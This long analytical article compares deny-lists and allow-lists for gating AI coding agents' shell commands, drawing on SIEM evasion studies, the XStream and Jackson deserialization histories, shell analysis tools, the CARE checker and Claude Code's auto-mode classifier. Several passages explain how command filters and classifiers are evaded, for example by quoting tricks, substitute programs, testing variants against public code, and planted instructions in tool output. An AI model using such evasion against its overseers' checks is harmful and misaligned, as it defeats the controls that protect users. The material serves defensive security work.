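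Checking the command after the shell has processed it would handle the quotation marks in the first row, at least on Linux. It wouldn't help with the other four rows, because the shell passes `-u` and `--utc` along unchanged, and only `date` treats them as the same option. A rule's author would have to know how every program the rule mentions interprets its arguments. The researchers evaded almost half of the Sigma rules even though those rules are already applied at a late stage. Windows records a program start when the program's real name and arguments are available, and most disguises have been removed by then.

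### Looking for near misses

Uetz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to rewrite the rules to cover every variation. They built AMIDES, a program that raises an alert when an event resembles a rule without matching it.

AMIDES removes quotation marks and similar characters from a command line, splits it into words and gives rare words more weight. It then sorts the command line using a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to group things. The bad examples come from the search terms in the Sigma rules, and the ordinary ones come from two weeks of normal program starts. Using the rules as examples spares defenders the slow work of staging and recording attacks. A version trained on recorded attacks did no better.

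The ordinary events came from an organisation with more than 50,000 users. The researchers tested AMIDES on the following two weeks of events, together with 512 evasions they had written themselves. It detected 358 (70%) of the evasions and raised no false alerts on about 74 million harmless events. It also lists the rules an attacker probably evaded, and the right rule was in the top ten for 95% of the evasions it detected.

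Users can make AMIDES more sensitive, but it then produces more false alerts. A setting that detected 75% of the evasions would produce about nine false alerts for every true one. It would detect 26 more evasions but raise roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks, or about 250 a day.

The lack of false alerts at the normal setting is impressive, but it may depend on the machines the data came from. They ran a remotely controlled browser and a few related applications, such as document viewers, and only 266 different program names appeared in four weeks. A programmer's computer, or one used by an AI agent, runs a much more varied set of commands, and more of them would probably resemble an attack.

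### Comparing the two studies

The studies tested different things, so the 44% for specialists' rules and the 69.0–98.6% for programmers' lists are not evidence that the specialists did better.

Uetz and colleagues mostly kept the same program and rewrote its arguments, whereas Chen and Lin allowed any program that had the same effect. A Sigma rule that detected every rewritten version of a command might still miss a different program that does the same job, and the study of Sigma rules wasn't designed to test this. The studies also count failures differently, because each Sigma rule is assessed separately, but a whole deny-list counts as incomplete if its rules together fail to block even one way of getting the same effect.

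The purpose of each rule is clearer in the Sigma study, because the rules come with a title, a description and often a link to a report on the attack. But a person had to examine each rule, so the study covers 292 of them and provides little evidence about other kinds. Chen and Lin could examine 1,709 lists because their method is automatic, but it leaves uncertainty about what the lists' authors intended.

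Neither study counts real attacks. Uetz and colleagues found no reliable data on how often attackers evade SIEM rules, and Chen and Lin assume that an adversary can choose the agent's commands. Their results show how many lists and rules would fail against someone who looks for a gap, but not how often anyone has looked or how many accidents the same lists have prevented.

### XStream changes its default

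Two Java libraries provide a longer record of a deny-list under attack. They didn't block commands, but they had much the same problem.

Programs often save their data as text and rebuild it later, a step called deserialization. In Java, the data consists of objects, and each object's class defines what it can do. If the saved text includes class names, the library that rebuilds the data creates objects of those classes, so someone who can alter the text can choose a class that the program's author never expected. Security researchers use the term "gadgets" for classes that can be made to run commands when a program rebuilds or uses them. A library can refuse known gadgets with a deny-list of class names, but every other library that an application includes may bring in new ones.

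XStream converts Java objects to XML and back. Its makers wanted it to handle almost any class, which let an attacker run commands on a server by altering the XML. In February 2014 they released version 1.4.7, which by default no longer handled the class used in the known attack. It also let developers list types to permit or refuse. David (2014) edited a draft of the project's security documentation and sent back a version with a warning that common libraries might contain other dangerous combinations that were "simply unknown".

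Developers had to set up these permissions themselves, and XStream remained open by default for those who didn't. In May 2017, version 1.4.10 started to warn those developers, but it also reopened the 2014 vulnerability for them. The project fixed it again in October 2018.

In September 2020, XStream added an internal deny-list to protect people who had configured it badly. The next five releases, from November 2020 to August 2021, fixed 29 vulnerabilities listed in the public CVE catalogue, all affecting applications that hadn't set up XStream's permissions. The releases fixed one, two, eleven, one and fourteen in turn, so there was no sign that the list was nearing completion. The vulnerability fixed in November 2020 already had a CVE number from 2017, for a plugin that connected XStream to Apache Struts, a web application framework.

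The release of 22 August 2021 changed the default to an allow-list. The project's advisory, published in GitHub's *ghsa-8jrj-525p-826v* (2021), says a deny-list "cannot be secured for general purpose". For seven and a half years, users had already been able to permit only the types they needed, and according to the advisory, the vulnerability didn't affect anyone who had followed the recommendation to do so.

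The three releases after the change, up to November 2024, fixed four more vulnerabilities. All four let an attacker crash or stall a program, but not run commands in it. This is what one would expect if the allow-list worked, but it isn't proof, since researchers may have paid less attention to XStream once its default was safer.

### Jackson stops adding to its list

Jackson handles JSON, another common text format, and its component jackson-databind turns JSON into Java objects. Fewer of its users were at risk, because an attack worked only if the application accepted JSON from untrusted sources, included a library with a gadget, and used a feature called default typing or an equivalent setting. Application developers had to turn the feature on, but Jackson's maintainers accepted some responsibility because their documentation hadn't included a warning about the danger.

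Whenever someone reported a new gadget, the project added it to a deny-list, which eventually contained about 90 classes from 30 to 40 libraries. Sonatype, a company that sells tools for finding vulnerable components, linked about 23 CVEs to the problem.

Jackson maintainer cowtowncoder argued in *Add abstraction PolymorphicTypeValidator, for limiting subtypes allowed by default typing, @JsonTypeInfo* that the set of dangerous classes is "unbounded", so blocking them wouldn't work in the long term. Jackson 2.10 added a way to turn on default typing that requires developers to specify the types they accept. Debian (2019) packaged that version on 29 September. The old methods still worked, but the project added warnings to them and planned to remove them in version 3.0.

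Jackson's maintainers gradually stopped extending the deny-list in version 2.9, which remained for people who hadn't upgraded. They explain that each addition meant handling a report, requesting a CVE number and publishing a release, which had become more effort than it was worth. From 15 September 2020, the project added a class only if it was part of Java itself or of a public library that at least 20 others depended on. During 2021 that threshold rose from 200 to 2,000. After December 2021 the project accepted no more reports of this kind.

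These thresholds make sense for maintainers with limited time, since a gadget in a popular library puts more applications at risk. But a gadget in an obscure library is just as dangerous to an application that uses it. Anyone still using version 2.9's list in 2021 was relying on one that the maintainers had decided to leave incomplete.

The new design has had faults too. OSV's *CVE-2026-54512* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes one present since version 2.10.0. For some types, Jackson compared only part of the name with the developer's allow-list, so a forbidden class could get through. The maintainers have fixed it. The new design also kept a small deny-list to block types so general that permitting them permits almost anything. OSV's *CVE-2026-83557* reports that this list lacked a type about as general as one already on it. Jackson had adopted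 the new design to avoid this kind of mistake, though nobody had found a way to run code through the gap by deserialization alone.

### What the change cost other projects

XStream's new default broke applications that relied on types nobody had permitted. Axon, a Java framework that used XStream by default, had to add its own types to the allow-list. A commenter on the Axon project reported that the change was breaking projects that used Axon and Spring, another Java framework.

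Atlassian upgraded XStream in Confluence, its software for shared documents, but left the allow-list off by default, as XStream itself had done for seven years. In *Confluence 7.18 beta is available now*, Atlassian says it did this to "minimise disruption" and admits that it was choosing between security and stability. Administrators can turn the allow-list on, but they might never hear of it.

Atlassian later gave developers a more gradual approach in its *Migration guide*, last updated in September 2025. The guide recommends starting with a deny-list for quick protection against known threats, then finding out which types the application uses, and finally switching to an allow-list. This is a reasonable use of a deny-list if developers reach the last step, though some may not have to. Atlassian's *modes comparison* recommends an allow-list for untrusted data from outside, but accepts a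 deny-list for older projects that use types in complicated ways.

### What the makers of agents did

Google and Anthropic have kept deny rules in their agents while telling users not to treat the rules as a security boundary. Chen and Lin found that a deny-list built into Claude Code, which Anthropic maintains itself, was incomplete, and they reported it to Anthropic.

According to Chen and Lin, OpenAI's Codex at first had no command gate and relied on the model's judgement and a sandbox that limited which files it could reach. OpenAI later added command rules as an experimental feature. If someone forgets to write a rule for a command, the sandbox should still limit what that command can do.

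None of the three could simply copy XStream. An application usually saves and rebuilds the same classes, so its developers can identify and list them once, but an agent may need a command that nobody on the project has run before.

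## Can better parsing or a trained classifier rescue the deny-list?

Nobody can list in advance every command an AI agent will need, so repairing the deny-list is an attractive alternative to replacing it with an allow-list. Most filters are crude because they search raw text. A better filter could work out what a command will do and apply its rules to that. Alternatively, a classifier trained on examples could score each command without hand-written rules.

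### Reducing a command to canonical form

A filter that follows the shell's quoting rules can turn `"date" -u` into `date -u` before comparing it with the deny-list. It can also identify the command name, so it no longer blocks `echo save the date`. Parsing therefore reduces both missed commands and false refusals, with almost no overhead.

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for AI agents' commands that starts this way. Without running anything, the checker applies a fixed set of rewrites in one pass, which remove outer layers (such as a shell started only to run another command), undo quoting and decode some encoded text. It keeps the original text alongside the rewritten version so that its rules can match either.

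A checker has to evaluate some disguised commands as well as parse them. If a script builds a program's name by joining two strings, the checker has to join them too. For PowerShell, Li, Chen and colleagues parse a script into a tree, find the branches that look obfuscated, and emulate only those to recover the hidden text. But emulation can't recover a value that the script will fetch from somewhere else.

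How much a checker needs to know varies from line to line:

| Line | What the checker needs to identify the program | Where it can get this |
|---|---|---|
| `"date" -u` | The shell's quoting rules | The text |
| `clock=date; $clock -u` | Those rules and the effect of the assignment | The text |
| `$clock -u` | The variable's current value | The running shell |
| `$(cat choice) -u` | The contents of the file `choice` | The file, if nobody changes it first |
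| `sh report` | Everything the script will do | The script, and whatever the script reads or starts |

*Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) presents Smoosh, a mathematical model of the shell that also runs as a working shell. In three sets of tests, Smoosh followed the standard more closely than any of seven existing shells. Its two central functions take up only about 1,000 lines of code, so the shell's behavior, though strange, can be described in exact rules that a checker could use.

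But in the model, much of that behavior depends on the machine. Smoosh can make 40 kinds of request to the operating system, 24 of them about files. Greenberg and Blatt also built a simulated operating system, which lets a user step through a script without affecting the real machine. The simulation tracks which files exist but not what they contain, and it can't run external programs. Given the value of `clock`, it can expand `$clock -u`, but not a line that depends on the contents of `choice`.

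Even a perfect copy of the standard's rules would sometimes predict the wrong result. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 places where the standard leaves the shell's behavior "unspecified" and 17 where it leaves it "undefined". Smoosh always handles these cases the same way, but other shells may handle them differently. For example, if a line sets a variable and redirects output but names no command, Smoosh handles the redirection first, while Bash handles the variable first, so a gate built on Smoosh would predict the wrong order for Bash.

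Another way to deal with missing values is to wait until the shell has them. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues did this in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization* to make scripts run faster, not safer. Their compiler alternates between running a script and analysing it, because expansion often depends on the current state of the shell and the file system. A gate that worked like this would have the value of `$clock` by the time it had to allow or block the command, but it still wouldn't have any information about what a build tool was about to start.

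### Simulating a whole script

The newest work on shell analysis tries to predict what a script will do to the machine. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, present SaSh, which simulates a script with symbols in place of the values it doesn't know. This technique is called symbolic execution. The Steam updater that could delete all of a user's files shows how it works:

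1. Early in the script, a command tries to enter Steam's folder, and a variable stores the folder's path. SaSh can't tell whether the command will succeed, so it follows both possibilities.
2. If the command succeeds, the variable holds a path. If it fails, the variable is empty.
3. Hundreds of lines later, the script deletes everything under the stored path. SaSh has a written description of the deletion command, which states that the files it receives will no longer exist.
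4. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, finds that an empty variable would make the script delete from the root directory. SaSh reports this.

SaSh found the bug in the full 450-line updater in 4.8 seconds, and it gave no such warning about a corrected version.

The researchers collected 61 faulty scripts with 116 documented bugs. SaSh found 115 of the bugs and raised none of the same warnings about the corrected scripts. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that searches for suspicious patterns in a script's text, found 42. The researchers then rewrote the scripts containing those 42 bugs to do the same things in different words. ShellCheck found none of the rewritten bugs, and SaSh found all 42. Zero isn't ShellCheck's usual rate, because the new wording was chosen to expose this weakness, but an adversary would also choose wording to avoid detection.

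The result of 115 out of 116 probably overstates how well SaSh works, because the researchers studied the same scripts to decide which kinds of bug it should look for. Its results on other people's code are more convincing. It found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, whose maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

The bug SaSh missed was in a Debian script that deletes a folder the user specifies. Deleting a folder on request is normally correct. It was a bug here only because of what the developer intended, and deny-list rules don't record intentions either.

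SaSh looks for mistakes, and some of its shortcuts would be dangerous in a gate meant to stop an adversary. If it has no description of a command, it treats the command as having no effect, so it would treat a copy of `date` named `today` as doing nothing. It also skips code that a script sets to run when a signal arrives, and normally simulates only three rounds of a loop. These choices keep it from giving developers too many warnings about unlikely failures.

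In their earlier paper, Lazarek and colleagues had a more ambitious goal, which was to provide guarantees that cover every possible run of a script. They also proposed that a language model draft descriptions of commands from their manuals, and that software test each draft by running the command. Human experts still write SaSh's descriptions, which cover only a small set of commands.

Descriptions matter because canonical form can't add a missing program to a deny-list. Most of the gaps that Chen and Lin found would remain however well the gate parsed each command. With a description of every command's effects, a defender could write one rule against printing the secret file, and the software would find the commands that do it. Defenders could produce many of the descriptions with a search like ShellSieve's, but programs that users write themselves would still have no description.

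### Harmless, harmful or unknown

By Rice's theorem, an analyser that is never wrong must sometimes give no answer, so it needs three verdicts. For the `date` filter, "harmless" means the analyser has shown that a line won't run `date`, "harmful" means it has shown that the line will, and "unknown" covers everything else.

What the gate does with "unknown" decides what kind of list it is:

- If the gate permits unknown lines, it is still a deny-list. An adversary can look for a line that the analyser can't resolve, such as one that takes the program's name from a file.
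- If it refuses them, it runs only what the analyser has shown to be harmless. It has become an allow-list, with proofs in place of names.
- If it sends them for review, it is also an allow-list, with a slower check for whatever doesn't match.

Better parsing helps in all three cases, because it moves lines out of the unknown group.

Software can make this choice without showing the user an "unknown" verdict. SaSh treats commands it has no description for as harmless. CARE's verdicts are "allow", "warn" and "deny", but "warn" means it found moderate evidence of danger. A command that triggers none of its checks scores zero and runs, so CARE is still a deny-list in the way that matters most. It does refuse a line it can't parse if the line also contains strong signs of danger.

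SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI got past the command filters of ten agents, while the eleventh, which evaluated commands in several steps before judging them, blocked every test. That result supports analysing commands before matching them, but passing one set of tests can't show that the eleventh filter would block every attack.

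### Scoring commands

A classifier gives every command a score, including commands that nobody has written a rule for. Windows defenders have tried this for years. In *Revoke-Obfuscation*, a 2017 Black Hat talk, Bohannon and Holmes presented a way to detect obfuscated PowerShell, developed jointly by researchers at Microsoft and the security company Mandiant. According to the conference's summary of the talk, malicious use is hard to pick out because attackers, administrators and many legitimate products all rely on PowerShell. Detecting obfuscation solves only part of this problem, because a company may obfuscate a script to protect its code, and an attacker may type a harmful command in plain text.

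CARE gives a more recent picture of what scoring can do. It combines a set of rules with a language model, and its score is a weighted sum of four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

The first number reflects what the command and its options usually do, and the second reflects which files it touches and whether it writes to them. The third comes from 139 known dangerous patterns, and the fourth from suspicious features of the syntax. CARE allows a command if its total score is below 0.15 and denies it if the total is 0.35 or more. If a command's meaning scores 0.6 and everything else scores zero, the total is 0.18, which falls in the "warn" range. In that range, CARE denies the command if its check of meaning, paths or patterns found especially strong evidence, and otherwise leaves the decision to a language model.

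Liu and colleagues tested CARE and several alternatives on 220 harmful and 329 harmless commands.

| Checker | Harmful commands caught | Harmless commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a trained model from OpenAI | 30% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, a trained model from Meta | 40% | 1.2% |
| Granite Guardian, a trained model from IBM | 82% | 46% |
| General language model acting as judge | 67% | 11% |
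| CARE | 76% | 0.9% |

The three trained models performed badly, but they were trained to recognise unsafe text. A model trained to recognise dangerous shell commands might do much better. CARE also had an advantage because it was tuned on other commands from the same collections as the test commands, although close variants of the test commands were kept out of the tuning set.

CARE's 0.9% comes from stopping three of 329 harmless commands. With so few errors, the true rate for commands like these could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.6%. In further tests, CARE stopped between 8% and 13% of harmless commands, partly because those tests deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous. Developers type such commands too.

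Lowering the thresholds catches more attacks but also blocks many more harmless commands. When the researchers moved the lower threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 and ran CARE without its language model, it caught 97% of harmful commands instead of 76%, and stopped 23% of harmless ones instead of 1.8%.

The language model made CARE more permissive, which helped in one test and hurt in another. In the main test, it cut false alarms from six to three without missing any more attacks. The second test used 600 commands that a language model had written when asked for attacks, 449 of which succeeded in a sandbox with no checker in place. With CARE's rules alone, which are cheaper to run, 224 got through and succeeded. Adding the language model raised that to 315. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the same model wrote and judged the commands.

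### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful commands are rare. Suppose one command in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful commands while stopping only 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10 million commands:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the detector stops about 10,000 of them.

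Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms are real, or about one in 100. In general, if *p* is the share of commands that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001% for half the alarms to be real. Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change that proportion.

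Liu and colleagues work through the same problem for CARE, assuming that 1% of commands are harmful. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would catch 76 harmful ones, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90, so nearly half its alarms would be real. If only one command in 100,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give about one real alarm in 1,200. Both shares of harmful commands are assumptions, and the true share presumably differs a great deal between an agent working on a private project and one that reads strangers' web pages.

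The harm from false alarms depends on what the gate does next. An agent that runs 1,000 commands a day would trigger about one false alarm a day from the 99% detector. If the gate refused the command, most people could tolerate that. If it asked the user instead, the user would see about 100 false alarms over roughly three months before the first real one, and would probably approve that one out of habit.

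False alarms can be much rarer on machines that do the same few things all day, like those on which AMIDES raised none. Even if its true false-alarm rate were one in 25 million events, the highest rate plausible given that result, nearly all its alarms would be real if one event in 100,000 were harmful. A programmer's agent is unlikely to behave as predictably as those machines.

Detection rates are also averages over a fixed set of commands, but an adversary can choose which ones to send. If each attempt independently had CARE's 24% chance of getting through, five attempts would give the adversary a 75% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a rule that stops one version of a command often stops similar ones. But CARE's code is public, so an adversary could test versions on a private copy and send only one that passes. Liu and colleagues describe CARE as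 partial risk reduction and recommend keeping a sandbox behind it.

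## Why is an allow-list preferred, and what does a fast path do?

Better parsing and scoring improve a deny-list, but a command still runs whenever the gate doesn't flag it. With an allow-list, a command runs immediately only if someone has already approved it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this approach in 1975 as "fail-safe defaults", crediting a suggestion E. Glaser made ten years earlier.

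### Fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They argue that the designers of any large system won't have thought properly about some of its objects, so denying access by default is safer. They also point out that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something it should have allowed, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal.

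Omissions from an allow-list are more likely to be reported than omissions from a deny-list. In an exam where candidates aren't supposed to know the time, a candidate will complain within minutes if the administrator forgot to allow the calculator. But a candidate who finds a calendar program that the administrator forgot to block has every reason to keep quiet.

An allow-list improves through ordinary use because each complaint about a missing permission identifies an entry that people need. People discover a gap in a deny-list only if they look for it or it causes visible harm. However, people almost never report excessive permissions, so an allow-list edited after every complaint tends to grow too broad.

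The same principle applies when the gate itself fails. If it crashes, times out or can't parse a line, it should refuse the command or ask about it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program built this way that sits between an agent and its tools. A language model labels each tool by what it can do, such as spend money or delete things, and the user's rules refer to those labels. The program asks the user if no rule applies, or if the model fails to answer, gives an invalid answer or has low confidence. A safe default helps only with failures that the gate can detect, so the program may still apply the wrong rule if the model is confident and wrong.

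### Government guidance on allow-lists

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends the same default for whole programs. To help stop malware and unlicensed software, it recommends technologies that let only the applications and components an organisation has authorised run on a machine. "Whitelist" is an older term for the list of what is authorised.

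The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, calls this application control. The main steps in *Implementing application control* (2025) are to identify the approved applications, write rules that let only those run, and keep the rules up to date. The Directorate excludes several measures that people might mistake for application control, including a portal for installing approved software, filters on web downloads, and reputation checks before a program runs. None of these by itself limits a machine to the programs its owner has approved.

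The Directorate accepts rules based on a file's fingerprint, on its publisher's signature together with the product's name, or on its path, provided users can't change the approved files and folders. It rejects rules based on file names because names are too easy to change. It advises organisations to build the list from what their work requires instead of approving whatever is already on their machines, because those machines may hold programs that nobody would have approved.

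Australian rules for government systems also cover scripts and software libraries, and they stop ordinary users from running PowerShell and similar script engines. Most office workers don't need those engines, but a programmer's agent needs a shell. Application control also usually decides whether a program may run, not which arguments it may have. A gate for an agent's commands therefore needs narrower rules and a way to handle unfamiliar commands other than refusing them.

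### The fast path

The usual answer is to let approved commands through immediately and examine everything else. A gate with a fast path works like this:

1. The gate parses the line, reduces it to canonical form and separates it into individual commands.
2. If any of them matches the deny-list, the gate refuses the line.
3. If every command matches a narrow rule on the allow-list, the line runs at once. This is the fast path.
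4. Anything else goes to the slow check, which may be a person, another program, a language model or a trial run in a sandbox.
5. The slow check permits the line or refuses it. Its permission covers this one line, and a similar line tomorrow gets its own review unless someone writes a rule for it.

A fast path can save a lot of time. In tests by Liu and colleagues, checking a command with fixed rules took 0.34 milliseconds on average, while checkers based on language models took between 17 and 460 milliseconds. At those speeds, checking 10,000 commands would take about three and a half seconds with the rules and 77 minutes with the slowest model. If nine in ten commands took the fast path, that model would check the rest in less than eight minutes. A person who spends ten seconds on each decision would need nearly 28 hours for all 10,000 commands and just under three hours for the remaining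 tenth.

Claude Code has a gate of this kind, called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with whatever the user's own rules permit. It also immediately runs edits to files inside the project. These edits can do damage, but the developer can see and undo them through the project's version history. A designer can therefore justify a fast path for an action by showing that it is either harmless or reversible.

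Other actions, including shell commands that no rule permits, go to a classifier, a language model instructed to judge them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the tools' output because a web page or file could contain planted instructions. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents.

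The slow check also has a fast path. The classifier first answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and reasons at length only about the actions it would block. In Anthropic's tests, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. Adding the longer reasoning cut that to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the classifier sometimes reversed a correct block after reasoning further.

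When the classifier refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and may try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings in the user. Most false alarms therefore lead to just one retry, which is much less of a burden for the agent than it would be for a person answering prompts.

### What a safe rule must fix

A command on the fast path runs without further review, so the rule that permits it must specify everything that determines the command's effect. Suppose an allow-list permits any line that starts with `date`, to let people run `date -u`. The table shows what that rule leaves unspecified.

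| What the rule must fix | What "starts with `date`" leaves open | What a narrow rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| The program's identity | A different program named `date` in a directory that PATH lists earlier | The file `/usr/bin/date`, which users can't modify |
| The arguments | An option that sets the clock, for a user with the power to do so | `-u` or no argument |
| The text | Variables, nested commands, a second command after a semicolon, output sent over an existing file | One command made up of literal words |
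| Child processes | Nothing much for `date`, but any program at all if the rule permits a build tool | No permission to start other programs |
| The environment | Variables that make the system load extra code into the program | A fresh environment with a few fixed settings |

When a line is literal text, the gate compares the same words that the program will receive. The gate only has to check whether a line contains a variable, not predict the variable's expansion or determine whether it is dangerous. The drawback is that many harmless lines go to the slow check.

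An allow-list needs to check each command's arguments as well as split the command line correctly. According to Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)*, the agent splits a line at common operators that join commands, then compares only the start of each part with its rules. A rule that permits `git` therefore permits everything `git` can do, from showing the project's history to sending work to a server.

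The operating system has to enforce the condition on child processes, as Linux does under sudo's noexec setting. The environment also includes settings files as well as variables. Many programs read these files from the current directory, and in a stranger's project, the stranger wrote them.

Listing a directory can meet all five conditions, but running a project's tests can't, because the tests are programs that the project's authors chose, and those programs may start others. Developers will want to permit tests because they run them all day.

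In practice, users write much looser rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also gives figures of 5% for rules that permit any shell command and 43% for rules that permit an interpreter with any arguments, which allow nearly as much, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, using a list of known broad rules to identify them. That list is itself a deny-list, and Anthropic accepts that any such list will be incomplete.

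### A comparison over 10,000 commands

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands. Of these, 9,000 are familiar and harmless, and match narrow rules on the allow-list. The other 1,000 are unfamiliar, and 5 of those are harmful.

If five of 10,000 commands are harmful and a deny-list names four of them, it lets the fifth through. Nobody complains about the list, because the 9,995 harmless commands run without delay.

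With the allow-list, 9,000 commands take the fast path and 1,000 go to the slow check. If the slow check catches a share *q* of harmful commands, the number that run is on average

5(1 − *q*).

This is below 1 only if *q* is greater than 0.8. With a reviewer who catches three in four harmful commands, the allow-list would do slightly worse than this deny-list and would also require 1,000 reviews. More generally, if the deny-list names a share *d* of the harmful commands that actually turn up, the allow-list does better when *q* is greater than *d*.

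An adversary who knows the deny-list can send five harmful commands that aren't on it, and all five will run. This effectively reduces *d* to zero, so the allow-list does better for any *q* above zero.

| Gate | Harmful commands that run, if they arise by accident | If an adversary avoids the deny-list |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-list only | 1 | 5 |
| Allow-list, *q* = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Allow-list, *q* = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
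| Allow-list, *q* = 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both lists, *q* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The last row shows why real gates usually combine a deny-list with a slow check. The deny-list stops the four accidents it names, and the slow check may catch the fifth. Against the adversary, the deny-list neither helps nor hurts. This assumes that the slow check is as good at catching the unlisted command as the listed ones. It may be worse, since a command that the list's author overlooked may look innocent to a reviewer too.

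The value *d* = 0.8 is generous for a short list. Chen and Lin found that incomplete lists meant to stop a file from being read lacked 217 commands on average. Such a list can still have a high *d* against accidents, because people and models tend to make mistakes with the common commands, but not against someone choosing from the commands it lacks.

An adversary may also try to fool the slow check by making a command look like routine maintenance or hiding it among a hundred dull ones. *q* may therefore be much lower for attacks than for accidents. But it can't fall below zero, so in this example the allow-list never does worse than a deny-list that the adversary has read.

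All these figures depend on one further assumption, which is that none of the harmful commands matches the allow-list. If a loose rule lets just one of the five onto the fast path, the number that run becomes

1 + 4(1 − *q*),

which is at least 1 even if the slow check is perfect. No reviewer, however good, could then make the allow-list better than the deny-list against accidents. A careless rule can waste all the effort that goes into reviewing the other commands.

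### How much does the slow check catch?

Chen and Lin cite Anthropic's figure for approval fatigue, that users approve 93% of requests. By August 2026, Anthropic put it at 97%. Neither figure is the rate at which users approve harmful commands, which is 1 − *q*.

Suppose 1,000 requests include five harmful ones, as in the example, and users approve 93% of the total, refusing 70. If those 70 include all five harmful requests, *q* is 1. If all 70 are harmless requests that users refused for another reason, perhaps because they disliked the agent's approach, *q* is 0. When harmful requests are this rare, the approval rate gives almost no information about *q*.

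A better way to find *q* is to show people a harmful request and see what they do. Anthropic did this in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

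Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when they saw it early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate was about the same in long and short sessions.

With *q* = 0.136, an average of 4.3 of the five harmful commands in the example would run. That is far worse than the deny-list does against accidents and only slightly better than it does against the adversary. With the classifier, which stops 89%, an average of about 0.55 would run. Having a person also review every command would barely help, because the testers refused only six commands that the classifier had let through. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

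Anthropic published this study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were paid to work on someone else's machine and had less to lose than developers working with their own files, so developers may well do better than 13.6%. But developers may also do worse, because the commands in the study were clearly dangerous and real ones are often harder to recognise.

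The 89% shouldn't be treated as a general property of the classifier either. An earlier version caught 83% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted in sessions at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%, so the test can't show whether it is above or below the example's 0.8. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

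Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with purpose-built attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to make the improvements, so the 7% is probably slightly too low. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

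### Why people approve without looking

Approval fatigue is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 to 2013 that found that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when installing an application, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. The design of a warning greatly affected whether it worked. With agents, the request may also lack the information a reviewer needs.

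*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives figures for both the fatigue and the missing information. Of the study's 290 reports about agents, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of them, users had turned the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information (some reports fall into both groups). Prompts show the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

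Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were more careful about several types of action, including destructive commands.

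Of developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users presumably hear of more problems and see more prompts. The answers were self-reported by volunteers who don't represent developers in general, but few people exaggerate their own carelessness. The results suggest that training developers about the dangers wouldn't fix the slow check.

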